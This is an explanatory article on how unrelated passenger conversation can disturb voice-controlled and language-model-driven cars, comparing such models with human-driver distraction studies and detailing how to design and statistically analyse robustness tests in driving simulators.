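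One crash is enough to show that a misread command in a car on sale can have serious physical consequences, but not how often this happens, because nobody has published how many similar commands cars carried out correctly or how many failures went unreported. The owners' tests are in some ways better evidence than the crash, since other people can repeat them.

The crash also did not involve irrelevant conversation, because the driver was talking to the car and used its wake word. A perfect detector of device-directed speech would have let the command through, since such filters check only whether a remark is meant for the car, not whether the car interprets it correctly.

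Lynk & Co's remedy could still protect against chat. If no spoken words can switch off a moving car's headlights, it doesn't matter whether the words were a misread command or a remark to a passenger. But the driver may need voice control to recover from a mistake. According to World Journal, owners complained that the Z20 has no physical headlight switch, only a menu on the screen, which is hard to find and use in sudden darkness. A safer rule would let voice commands turn the lights on at any time but never off while the car is moving.

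### Cars that change how they drive

These reports are about lights and don't show how many cars on sale let a spoken remark change their speed, lane or route. The clearest public examples of cars that do are research vehicles. Talk2Drive, which turns spoken requests into settings for a conventional planner, ran in a Lexus RX450h on test tracks laid out as a highway, an intersection and a car park. Autoware reports that Talk2Drive reduced the rate at which the human driver had to take over by up to 75.9% compared with a system that did not adapt to the passenger. The passengers in these tests were making real requests, so the result doesn't measure the risk that a car will act on conversation not meant for it.

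Developers of a voice-controlled car could limit what any single remark can do, for example by letting it change the target speed only slightly. Banning voice control altogether would defeat the car's purpose. Slow responses also make mistakes harder to correct. Talk2Drive takes three to four seconds to respond when its language model runs in the cloud, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 80 to 110 metres in that time. If the system misread a remark and the passenger objected at once, the spoken correction would take just as long to have an effect.

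Talk2Drive can also store past interactions and use them to adapt its driving style to each passenger. This reduced takeovers further, by up to 65.2%. However, if a passenger told a friend on the phone "I'm in such a hurry these days" and the system mistook this for a request to drive faster, it could store the mistake in the passenger's profile, which could affect later trips. A test of a single drive would not detect this.

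## Human drivers in conversation

Tang and colleagues compare MIMO-VLA with human drivers, who also drive while others talk about things unrelated to the road. Early in their paper, they state that people can talk and make decisions without one interfering with the other. Later they concede that irrelevant remarks may disturb a driver, though people tolerate this to some extent. They conclude that their model's decisions closely mirror those of human drivers, but they tested no people.

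They base this on how much better the model coped with irrelevant questions than with irrelevant sensor text. But for a human driver, losing the sensor text would be like having the windscreen covered, and almost any driver would cope better with a talkative passenger than with a covered windscreen.

### What conversation costs a driver

Conversation interferes with driving. Caird, Simmons and colleagues (2018), in *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?*, combined 93 studies with 4,382 participants. Compared with driving alone, talking on a phone slowed drivers' reactions, made them miss more signals and led to more collisions, even when the phone was hands-free. Talking to a passenger had similar effects, and the researchers describe the effects as moderate in both cases.

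An earlier analysis of 33 studies, *A meta-analysis of the effects of cell phones on driver performance* (Caird, Willness and colleagues, 2008), found that phone tasks slowed reactions by an average of 0.25 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in that time. Phone tasks affected reaction time more than steering, speed or following distance. In both analyses, drivers did little to compensate by slowing down or leaving a larger gap.

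These results are for drivers who take part in a conversation. A model that receives chat through an open microphone and never replies is more like a person who overhears a conversation, and overhearing seems to impair people much less. In *It is not good to talk* (Kunar, Cole and colleagues, 2018), people tracked four of eight moving discs on a screen, a test of attention without any driving. Taking part in a conversation made them slower and less accurate, but hearing a researcher's half of a phone conversation had no clear effect on either measure.

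When the researchers repeated the test with recorded conversations, the result depended on language. The table shows average response times.

| Listeners | Silence | Half a conversation | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 native speakers | 795 ms | 771 ms | 829 ms |
| 13 non-native speakers | 869 ms | 1,032 ms | 1,064 ms |

The differences for native speakers could easily be due to chance, but the groups are small, and an earlier study by other researchers found that overhearing half a conversation was distracting. If overhearing affects native speakers as little as these results suggest, a model that only overhears chat would have to be almost unaffected by it to match them. MIMO-VLA has to answer the questions it is asked, so it is fairer to compare it with people who are taking part in a conversation.

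It is less clear whether harder conversations do more harm. Kunar and colleagues found the same delay whether they asked people for their birthday or posed a dilemma about ageing, but volunteers had rated the two sets of questions fairly close in difficulty (2.9 and 3.9 out of 7). In *Vanishing point of attention*, Fredriksson, Yaici and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of difficulty in CARLA, the simulator in which MIMO-VLA drove. Ten students each drove for about ten minutes in silence and in three conversations, the hardest made up of mental arithmetic and logic problems. The students had no collisions in silence but averaged 2.3 per drive in the hardest conversation, where they noticed 59.8% of test signals, down from 93.1% in silence.

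Fredriksson and colleagues interpret this as a sudden collapse in performance once conversation and driving together demand too much. A study of ten people at four levels of difficulty is weak evidence for a threshold, and mental arithmetic is much more demanding than most small talk. But it shows that people can drive without a collision in CARLA and then crash repeatedly when they have to talk.

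### Passengers who can see the road

A passenger who sees a lorry pulling out can stop talking, but a caller doesn't know it is there. Merat and Jamson (2005), in *Shut Up I'm Driving!*, tested how much the timing of conversation matters. In a simulator, drivers recalled digits and judged sentences as a substitute for conversation. A "considerate passenger" set these tasks before and after a driving event, while an "inconsiderate passenger" and a phone version continued throughout.

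While drivers were just following another car, the three kinds of conversation had the same effect. During more difficult events, such as sudden braking, the inconsiderate passenger was as disruptive as the phone, and the considerate passenger was less disruptive. The considerate passenger was silent during these events, so the experiment shows that a well-timed pause helps, but not whether real passengers pause at the right moments.

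*Driving while conversing* (Charlton, 2009) studied more natural conversations and found that passengers in the car tended to talk less when driving became difficult. Drivers with these passengers did better than drivers on hands-free phones in approach speed, reaction time and avoiding hazards. Charlton also tested remote passengers who watched the driver's situation through a window into the simulator. Drivers did worse with them than with passengers in the car, so the advantage of having a passenger in the car did not come only from the passenger seeing the road.

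In *Passenger and Cell-Phone Conversations in Simulated Driving*, Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer measured how well drivers followed the instructions for their drive, which is closer to an agent's job. Drivers made more errors while talking on a phone than while talking to a passenger or driving without conversation.

These findings seem to conflict with the 2018 meta-analysis, which found that phone and passenger conversation impair driving to a similar degree. One possible explanation is that passengers help only if they are free to fall silent, and many experiments require them to keep talking. The Psychonomic Society's *Bringing a friend along for the ride* describes an experiment in which drivers responded substantially more slowly to a light during either kind of conversation.

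Crash evidence is mixed too. A review by Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues links distraction by passengers to a non-negligible share of crashes, while Charlton (2020) cites evidence that young drivers are safer with an adult passenger than alone.

When nobody in a car is driving, the passengers have little reason to watch the road or stop talking at a junction, so a self-driving car may not get this help from them. The software could instead withhold chat from the driving model in difficult scenes, provided that it can still pass on a warning.

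### Drivers who talk to an AI assistant

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study of people who talked to Google's Gemini Live while driving on public roads in Maryland. Three of the five researchers work for the consultancy Exponent and two for Google. Google paid for the study, helped plan it and took part in the decision to submit it for publication.

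The researchers recruited 32 drivers and excluded six, for reasons such as driving ability and equipment failure. Each participant wore a device that vibrated against the collarbone every three to five seconds, and had to press a switch on one finger in response. Missed or slow responses indicate that a task is taking up attention. Participants drove while following directions on a screen, and did this alone or together with one of four other tasks:

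- a hands-free phone call with a researcher;
- a single question to Gemini Live;
- a longer conversation with Gemini Live, on any topic;
- judging sums as true or false while memorising words, which served as a very demanding comparison.

| Task | Signals missed | Response time | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 28.7% | 0.89 s | 0.58 s |
| Phone call | 43.1% | – | 0.60 s |
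| Gemini Live, single question | 44.5% | – | 0.70 s |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.99 s | 0.63 s |
| Sums and memorised words | 52.3% | 1.03 s | 0.48 s |

The paper shows the two missing response times only in a graph. All the average glance times were well below the two-second limit in US safety guidelines. In the longer conversations, drivers did not miss more signals as time went on, at least over the six minutes with enough data.

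Talking to Gemini Live therefore seems to demand about as much attention as a phone call, and drivers missed one and a half times as many signals as they did with directions alone. They hardly noticed this. When asked about directions, phone calls and Gemini Live, the typical driver strongly disagreed that any of them had required a lot of mental effort.

The similarity to phone calls is also less exact than the table suggests. For the single question, the published statistics imply a 95% range from about 4 percentage points fewer missed signals than on the phone to about 7 points more. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that their test distinguishes poorly between moderately demanding tasks.

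The researchers conclude that the results support using such assistants safely in cars. This conclusion depends on earlier recordings of everyday driving, in which phone conversations were not associated with more crashes or near-crashes, probably because drivers choose when to talk and can stop when traffic gets difficult. The experiment did not measure braking, steering or crashes. The researchers could also exclude a trial if the driver made a mistake such as missing a turn, and they replaced excluded trials with practice ones. This may have removed some of the errors that distraction causes. When a learner driver stopped abruptly in front of the car, the researcher paused the conversation, as a considerate passenger would.

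In the simulator study *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people drive without an assistant, with one that played scripted remarks, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. Each drive took about 15 minutes and included four hazards, such as a child running into the road. Driving was steadier with the ChatGPT-based assistant than in the other two conditions, with less variation in acceleration and lane position.

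Bond and colleagues' drivers could choose whether and when to talk, and their routes had no turns. Bond and colleagues also did not measure reaction times, and a driver can hold a steady course but still brake late. The two studies are therefore compatible, since conversation may take up attention while also keeping a driver alert or calm. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a verbal task improved lane keeping towards the end of an 80- to 90-minute drive. A driving model does not get tired, so it can't benefit from conversation in this way.

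### Slower reactions and altered plans

People have limited attention, and composing a reply can take some of it away from the road. Psychologists often describe a reaction as the gathering of evidence until there is enough to act. In a simplified form,

response time = t + b / v,

where t is the time needed to sense a signal and move, b is the amount of evidence the person needs, and v is how fast they gather it. If t is 0.3 seconds, b is 1 and v is 2 per second, the response takes 0.8 seconds. Conversation could slow the gathering of evidence to 1.67 per second, or make the driver more cautious and raise b to 1.2. Either change would increase the response time to 0.9 seconds. Monk and colleagues cite modelling studies that found increased caution. In this account, the driver makes the same response, but later.

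A model like MIMO-VLA has no such threshold. It outputs an action every cycle, whether or not its input contains chat, so irrelevant text can change the action without delaying it. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts 0.25 seconds late travels an extra 3.5 metres before braking. At the same speed, a model that responds on time but steers half a degree off course moves the car about 12 centimetres sideways every second, even when there is no hazard.

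Long text can delay MIMO-VLA too, but the delay depends on the number of tokens, not on how absorbing the conversation is. A person can also abandon a conversation when a child runs into the road, whereas a remark stays in a model's input until software removes it.

The analogy between MIMO-VLA and human drivers holds only in part. Both can answer unrelated questions while driving, and in both cases ordinary measures of driving can miss a serious problem. Merat and Jamson found differences between considerate and inconsiderate passengers only in difficult events, and MIMO-VLA's driving score barely reflected its extra collisions. But the claim that people talk and drive without interference is wrong, and there is no direct evidence that the model closely mirrors them.

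### A matched test of people and models

Tang and colleagues compared questions about the road with unrelated questions, while most of the human studies compared conversation with silence. A matched test would need people and models to drive the same simulated routes under the same four conditions:

- silence, with an additional run for the model that contains neutral control text;
- unrelated conversation that the driver only overhears;
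- unrelated questions that the driver has to answer;
- equally difficult questions about the road.

Fredriksson and colleagues' system would be a good starting point because it can replay the same traffic in CARLA and already records people's reactions. Each kind of conversation should take place both on easy stretches and during hazards. The drivers should also receive route instructions, so that researchers can count missed turns. The simulator must keep running while the model calculates, or the results will not show any delay.

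Researchers should measure how long drivers take to brake after a hazard appears and, separately, how much conversation changes the car's path on easy stretches. If conversation only slows reactions, drivers should brake late but otherwise follow much the same path. If it alters their plans, the path should change even on an empty road. Both effects might occur in people and in models, and these measurements would let researchers compare their sizes.

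People remember hazards, so each person should face each hazard only once, and the conversation condition paired with it should rotate between people. A model that keeps no memory of earlier drives can repeat every scene hundreds of times. Researchers should compare each driver's results during conversation with the same driver's results in silence, but also report the raw collision rates. A model that collides in 30% of runs with or without conversation is unaffected by it, but still drives far worse than most people.

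## How to design and read a robustness test

Suppose a company has built a car that accepts spoken requests, and its driving model receives a transcript of everything the passengers say. Before selling it, the company wants to know whether unrelated conversation makes the car drive worse and whether good sensor data limits the harm. Tang and colleagues' experiment with MIMO-VLA answered neither question. The test described here uses one trained model in a closed-loop simulator and changes only the added text and the quality of the sensor data.

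### Crossing chat with sensor data

In every scene, the passenger gives a task instruction such as "turn left at the junction". The testers then add one of four kinds of text.

| Added text | Example |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Neutral control text | "Um, so, well, you know, anyway, I mean" |
| Irrelevant text | "That soup at lunch really needed salt" |
| Irrelevant text with driving words | "My brother turned right and found a soup place" |

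The three added texts should have the same number of tokens. Comparing neutral text with no text measures the effect of extra words, and comparing irrelevant text with neutral text measures the effect of content. Comparing the last two rows shows whether words like "right" make the effect worse.

The testers run all four with intact sensor data and again with degraded data, such as blurred camera images. The resulting eight conditions form a factorial design. Invented collision rates for four of them are enough to show the design's advantage.

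| Sensor data | Neutral text | Irrelevant text | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5% | 7% | +2 points |
| Degraded | 10% | 22% | +12 points |

The interaction is the 10-point difference between the two effects. Testers who changed one thing at a time would see chat add 2 points and degraded sensors add 5. They would probably expect collisions in 12% of runs with both, but the true figure is 22%. To claim that good sensor data protects the car from chat, testers need to find an interaction like this one. If chat added 2 points in both rows, better sensors would make the car safer overall but no less sensitive to chat.

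Whether chat and sensor degradation interact can depend on whether testers compare differences or ratios. If chat raises the collision rate from 5% to 10% with intact sensors and from 10% to 20% with degraded ones, it adds twice as many percentage points in the second case but doubles the rate in both. Testers should choose the comparison beforehand. Differences are usually better for safety because they measure the extra collisions.

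The degraded data must still let the car drive, unlike the irrelevant sensor text that left MIMO-VLA stationary. Researchers can use a few pilot runs to find a level of blur at which the car still finishes most routes. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a robot study, the Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) aimed for tasks that its robots would complete about half the time, because differences between models are easiest to see at that success rate.

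The test scenes also have to be ones where the instruction matters. For this reason, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of the effects of corrupting a robot model's text, used only LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. The equivalent for a car is a junction with several open exits, where the passenger often asks for one the car wouldn't take by default.

### Length, position, timing and transcription errors

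Adding a single remark about soup is a weak test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with made-up words, even 10 tokens changed some answers, but mostly not the ones that 10,000 tokens changed. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.08. A car that drives correctly in a given scene after a short remark may therefore fail there after ten minutes of talk, or the reverse.

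Position means where the remark appears in the model's input, before or after the instruction. A remark placed before the camera data, as in GridDriver, may also alter how the model represents the road.

Timing means when the passenger speaks, which could be on a straight road, on the approach to a junction or just as a cyclist pulls out. Testers should also record how long the remark stays in the context window, since it may still be there at the next junction.

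To test the effect of transcription errors, testers can play recorded conversation into the car's own microphones, run it through the car's speech recognition, and compare the result with a correct transcript. They should keep the instruction itself free of errors at first. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the car made a mistake because of the garbled conversation or because of an error in the instruction, such as "lift" for "left".

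Testing every combination would require 218 conditions. Three lengths, two positions, three timings and two kinds of transcript give 36 versions of each added text. Three kinds of added text and one condition without any bring the total to 109, and two sensor states double it. Drawing the length, position, timing and transcript at random for each scene, and using the same draw for all three added texts, takes fewer runs and still lets the main comparison cover the whole range of these settings.

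To find out which length or timing does the most harm, testers can run a small search and then a larger test. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) proposes 40 runs per disturbance to rank disturbances and 101 to show that a particular one does harm. With 40 runs per condition, a fall in success from 50% to 30% gives a ratio of 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 1.06, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The larger test needs new runs because the disturbance that looked worst in the search probably ranked there partly by chance.

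### Controls

Two runs with identical text can end differently. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scene five times with the same traffic seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Their score multiplies route completion by a penalty for collisions and broken rules. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

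*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identifies collisions and computer load as major sources of this variation. Load is a particular problem when testing chat because longer text takes more computing. If the simulator and the driving model share a computer, a talkative passenger could change how the simulated traffic behaves. Neutral text of the same length creates about the same load, which is another reason to compare chat with neutral text as well as silence.

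The testers should also count the vehicles and pedestrians in each run. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many it actually placed in the scene.

To measure the remaining variation, the testers run every scene twice with the same neutral text. If the outcome differs between these two runs in 12% of scenes, and between runs with neutral text and runs with chat in 15%, then most of the apparent effect of chat on individual scenes comes from simulator variation or chance in the model's choices.

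In another control, the passenger gives no instruction, which shows how often the car would make the requested turn anyway. As in the robot tests, an empty instruction field may itself disturb the model, so it is useful to add a control with a bland instruction such as "keep driving".

In the last control, testers change the instruction to a different valid one and score the two runs as a pair, as in Language2Drive, which checks each run against written criteria. For example, a car told to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road has to complete that stretch, so it can't pass by stopping early. Testers should run these pairs with chat as well as with neutral text, because a car might keep to its lane perfectly during a conversation but stop responding to requests.

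### What to measure

A car that stops at the first word of conversation would look safe on most measures, because it can't run into anything. Robots can also fail by not moving. When the task was to turn a cup upside down in the TRI LBM Team's study, one model did not leave its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated runs.

Dividing collisions by distance helps compare runs of different lengths. Suppose a car has four collisions in 40 kilometres with neutral text and two in 5 kilometres with chat. It has half as many collisions with chat, but four times as many per kilometre (0.4 against 0.1). The rate is undefined for a car that never moves, so a test also needs a measure of progress.

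| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change in planned path | Average distance between plans with chat and with neutral text, minus the average distance between two plans with the same neutral text | Whether the new path is worse |
| Collisions per kilometre | All collisions divided by all kilometres driven | Near misses, and cars that hardly move |
| Progress | Share of the route completed, with wrong turns counted separately | Damage done on the way |
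| Harmful flips per scene | Share of scenes that the car usually handles with neutral text and usually fails with chat | Changes too small to alter the outcome |

The change in planned path is best measured open-loop, so that the model plans from identical images each time.

A composite score is a poor substitute for these four measures. A car that forces its way through can score well on route completion and the largest fall in driving score, which Hamid and colleagues recommend as the main measures instead of the infraction score. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between two parked cars until nothing could pass. In the blocked gaps, SimLingo made contact in all 12 runs and averaged a driving score of 52.2, compared with averages of 37.8 to 40.6 for the models that always stopped.

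Their alternative, decision accuracy, uses some scenes in which the car should go and others in which it should stop:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the way is open + share of stops where it is blocked).

A car that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. SimLingo averaged 0.28 over three sets of scenes. BridgeDrive, another learned driving model, scored 0.26, although its driving score was among the highest.

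A test of how chat affects driving should report separately how often the car stops at blocked gaps and how often it passes cleanly through open ones. If conversation makes the car drive more cautiously, its stops might rise from 60% to 80% while its clean passes fall from 80% to 60%. Decision accuracy, the average of the two, would stay at 70% even though the car's behaviour had changed substantially.

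The same scenes can show that a car has become bolder before it causes a collision. Bulat and colleagues estimate the width at which a car attempts the gap in half of its runs. If that width is 2.8 metres with neutral text and 2.5 metres with chat, the conversation has made the car take tighter gaps. However, with 36 runs, the estimate for one model was 2.82 metres with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06, so confirming a 30-centimetre shift would take more runs.

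A robustness test should record near misses separately. In another set of scenes, the car passed a barrier without contact 42 times. In 15 of those passes it cleared the barrier by less than 13 centimetres, yet these runs had driving scores of 86 to 97.

### When a stable average hides changed answers

The clearest warning against relying on averages is the text-only experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026. They used up to 500 questions per test and ten passages of made-up words. Every model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each passage.

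For each question i, the researchers calculated

Δ_i = accuracy with added text − accuracy without it.

The average of Δ_i is the usual measure of robustness, but it lets gains and losses cancel out. The paper therefore also reports instability (the average size of Δ_i regardless of sign) and the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. All columns after the first are in percentage points.

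| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in average | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected questions. Gemini's average improved, but its accuracy fell by a similar amount on its worst-affected questions.

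Some of this drop would happen by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time with or without the added text, and answers it 20 times each way, the two accuracies will differ by about 13 points on average. Among many such questions, the 10% with the largest drops will show an average drop of about 28 points. The researchers estimated this chance effect from the answers without added text and subtracted it. GPT-4.1's raw drop was 30.7 points, of which they attributed 11.0 to chance. As a check, they picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the drop in the other half, which was 23.5 points.

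A driving test uses scenes instead of questions. The testers run each scene several times with neutral text and several times with chat, then count harmful and helpful flips separately. Running scenes twice with identical text shows how many flips to expect by chance.

The questions on which performance dropped differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro, so a company can't reuse a list of scenes in which chat disturbed a car running a different model. It also has to test the car with the settings it will have on the road, because settings can change the size of the drop. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

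A test that adds made-up words may understate the effect of irrelevant conversation. GPT-5.4 was tested with four kinds of added text and was least stable with a history of other questions and answers, which is the closest of the four to conversation.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in robot results. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a modified robot model with the original on 10,030 simulated tasks. The modified model succeeded in 661 tasks that the original failed and failed 484 that the original completed. The success rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points, although the outcome changed in 11.4% of tasks. The experiment didn't involve conversation, and some of the changes were probably due to chance, but reporting both percentages would be just as informative in a test of conversation.

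### How many runs

Suppose the car drives 20 times with chat and never collides. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. So at one-sided 95% confidence, the car could still collide in almost one drive out of seven. A two-sided 95% interval would put the upper limit at 16.8%. To show with the same one-sided confidence that the rate is below 1%, the car would need 299 drives without a collision.

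The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends Wilson or exact intervals in those cases. For rates in the middle, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that 10 runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 runs leave about 10.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the collision rate from 5% with neutral text to 15% with chat. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The number of independent runs in each condition is roughly

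(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 137.

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 141, so about 140 is a reasonable target.

With 20 runs per condition, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a significant result would be about 7%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that small studies miss most real effects and exaggerate those they find. Here, the smallest difference that could be significant is zero collisions in one condition and five in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points, so any significant result would be at least 2.5 times the true rise of 10 points.

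An interaction is even harder to detect. For the 10-point interaction in the invented example, the same formula adds up the variation in four conditions instead of two and gives about 293 runs per condition, or nearly 1,200 in total.

These numbers assume independent runs. Ten remarks during one drive are not ten independent tests, because a mistake after the second remark changes everything that follows. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, has the same problem with a series of jobs in one run, and its developers conclude that the analysis must treat the run as the unit or allow for the dependence between jobs. In a simple model, m related observations with a correlation of ρ reduce the effective sample by a factor of

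1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If 140 episodes come from 14 routes with ten episodes each and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the data are only as informative as 50 independent episodes.

### Using the same scenes in both conditions

In a paired test, McNemar's method uses only the scenes in which the outcome differs between neutral text and chat, because scenes where the car collides in both conditions or in neither show no difference between them. If chat causes a collision in six scenes and prevents none, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%. If it causes eight and prevents four, the probability is 39%.

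The number of scenes needed depends on how often the outcomes differ. Abuelsamen gives the formula

pairs = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

where δ is the difference in collision rates and d is the share of scenes with different outcomes. For a rise from 5% to 15%, δ is 0.10.

| Chat causes a collision | Chat prevents a collision | Scenes that differ (d) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of scenes | 0% | 10% | 77 |
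| 12.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 116 |
| 14.25% | 4.25% | 18.5% | 143 |

The last row shows the result expected if the two runs of a scene were unrelated, in which case pairing saves no runs. In the best case, pairing takes 154 runs (77 pairs) instead of about 280. Identical runs vary in CARLA, which moves a test towards the last row, so pairing helps less there than the matching seeds suggest. The runs with repeated neutral text give a first estimate of d, which testers would otherwise have to guess. Abuelsamen assumes 0.3 for robot hands and notes that published studies don't report d.

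### Showing that chat does little harm

Suppose the car collides once in 20 drives with neutral text and once in 20 with chat. The observed difference is zero, so no test would find it significant. However, the 95% interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) extends from a collision rate 19 percentage points lower with chat to one 19 points higher. The company has learned very little about its car, and it could find no significant difference for almost any car by running too few drives.

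To claim robustness, the testers have to choose an equivalence margin before the test, which is the largest increase in collisions that they would accept. The car passes if the upper end of the interval for the increase lies below the margin. Assuming that chat really has no effect and the collision rate is 5%, an 80% chance of passing takes about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / margin²

runs per condition. The constant 1.645 replaces 1.96 because only an increase matters. A margin of 5 points takes 235 runs per condition, and a margin of 2 points takes 1,467. Pairing can reduce this considerably. If the outcome differs in only 4% of scenes, 99 pairs are enough for the 5-point margin and 618 for the 2-point one.

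A 5-point margin might suit a set of deliberately difficult scenes, but it would be far too generous for everyday driving, where it could mean accepting a crash on one trip in twenty. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which can't be derived from statistics.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* comes close to this procedure. It reports a prediction, written down before the main run, that a loss of 5 to 15 percentage points would remain after a remedy, and a plan to compare the upper confidence bound with that range. Setting the range in advance guards against choosing a convenient standard afterwards. But the range was a prediction of the loss, and a margin has to state how much loss is acceptable.

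### Lessons from robot testing

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers report the exact test conditions, use several measures besides success, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed. In a test of irrelevant conversation, describing the failures would distinguish a car that took the exit its passengers happened to mention from one that braked whenever anyone spoke.

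The TRI LBM Team's study is an example of a careful comparison. The people running the physical robots did not know which model was in control. The operators ran every model, in random order, on one starting arrangement of objects before moving to the next, so that changes in lighting or wear affected all the models alike. Each model had 50 real runs or 200 simulated ones per task and condition. Other staff then rescored about 27% of the real runs and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those. A test-track study of a car could apply the same methods by playing the neutral text and the chat in random order and having someone judge the drives from video without sound.

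The team also required stronger evidence when it compared several models at once. The eight conditions of the chat test allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing them all would produce 1.4 false alarms on average, even if neither chat nor sensor quality had any effect. The testers should choose in advance the few comparisons that matter and divide the 5% among them.

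Testers can sometimes stop early. Looking at an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a running total of evidence. Applied to chat, it starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the testers multiply it by

1 + k × (progress with neutral text − progress with chat),

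where progress lies between 0 and 1, and k, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier pairs. If chat does no harm on average, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the testers can stop and report harm when it does. Suppose the car completes 90% of each route with neutral text and 60% with chat, and k is 0.5. Each pair multiplies the total by 1.15, and it passes 20 after 22 pairs.

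This method needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests of a fixed size. Part of the reduction comes from scoring progress, which distinguishes a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves. A test that scores only success or failure counts both as failures. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a similar test for success-or-failure scores. If either test reaches its maximum number of runs without a decision, the result does not show that chat is harmless, because showing that requires an equivalence margin.

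All of these calculations describe one trained copy of the model. If the company retrains the car, it has to repeat the test.

### Which conclusions the results permit

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Neutral text and chat both do harm, to the same degree | Added words disturb the car, whatever they mean |
| Chat does more harm than neutral text | The content of the chat disturbs the car |
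| Only chat with driving words does harm | Talk about manoeuvres is a risk, and there is no evidence of harm from other talk |
| Chat does more harm with degraded sensors, and the interval for the interaction excludes zero | Good sensor data gives some protection |
| Fewer collisions with chat, but also less distance | None about safety until the testers compare collisions per kilometre and progress |
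| Average unchanged, but more harmful flips than between identical runs | Chat makes the car unreliable in some scenes |
| No significant difference, but the interval extends past the margin | None: the test was too small |
| Interval below the margin, but the car ignores changed instructions | Chat does little harm, but the car does not follow its passengers either |
| Interval below the margin, and the car follows changed instructions during chat | The car is robust to this kind of chat in these scenes, within the margin |
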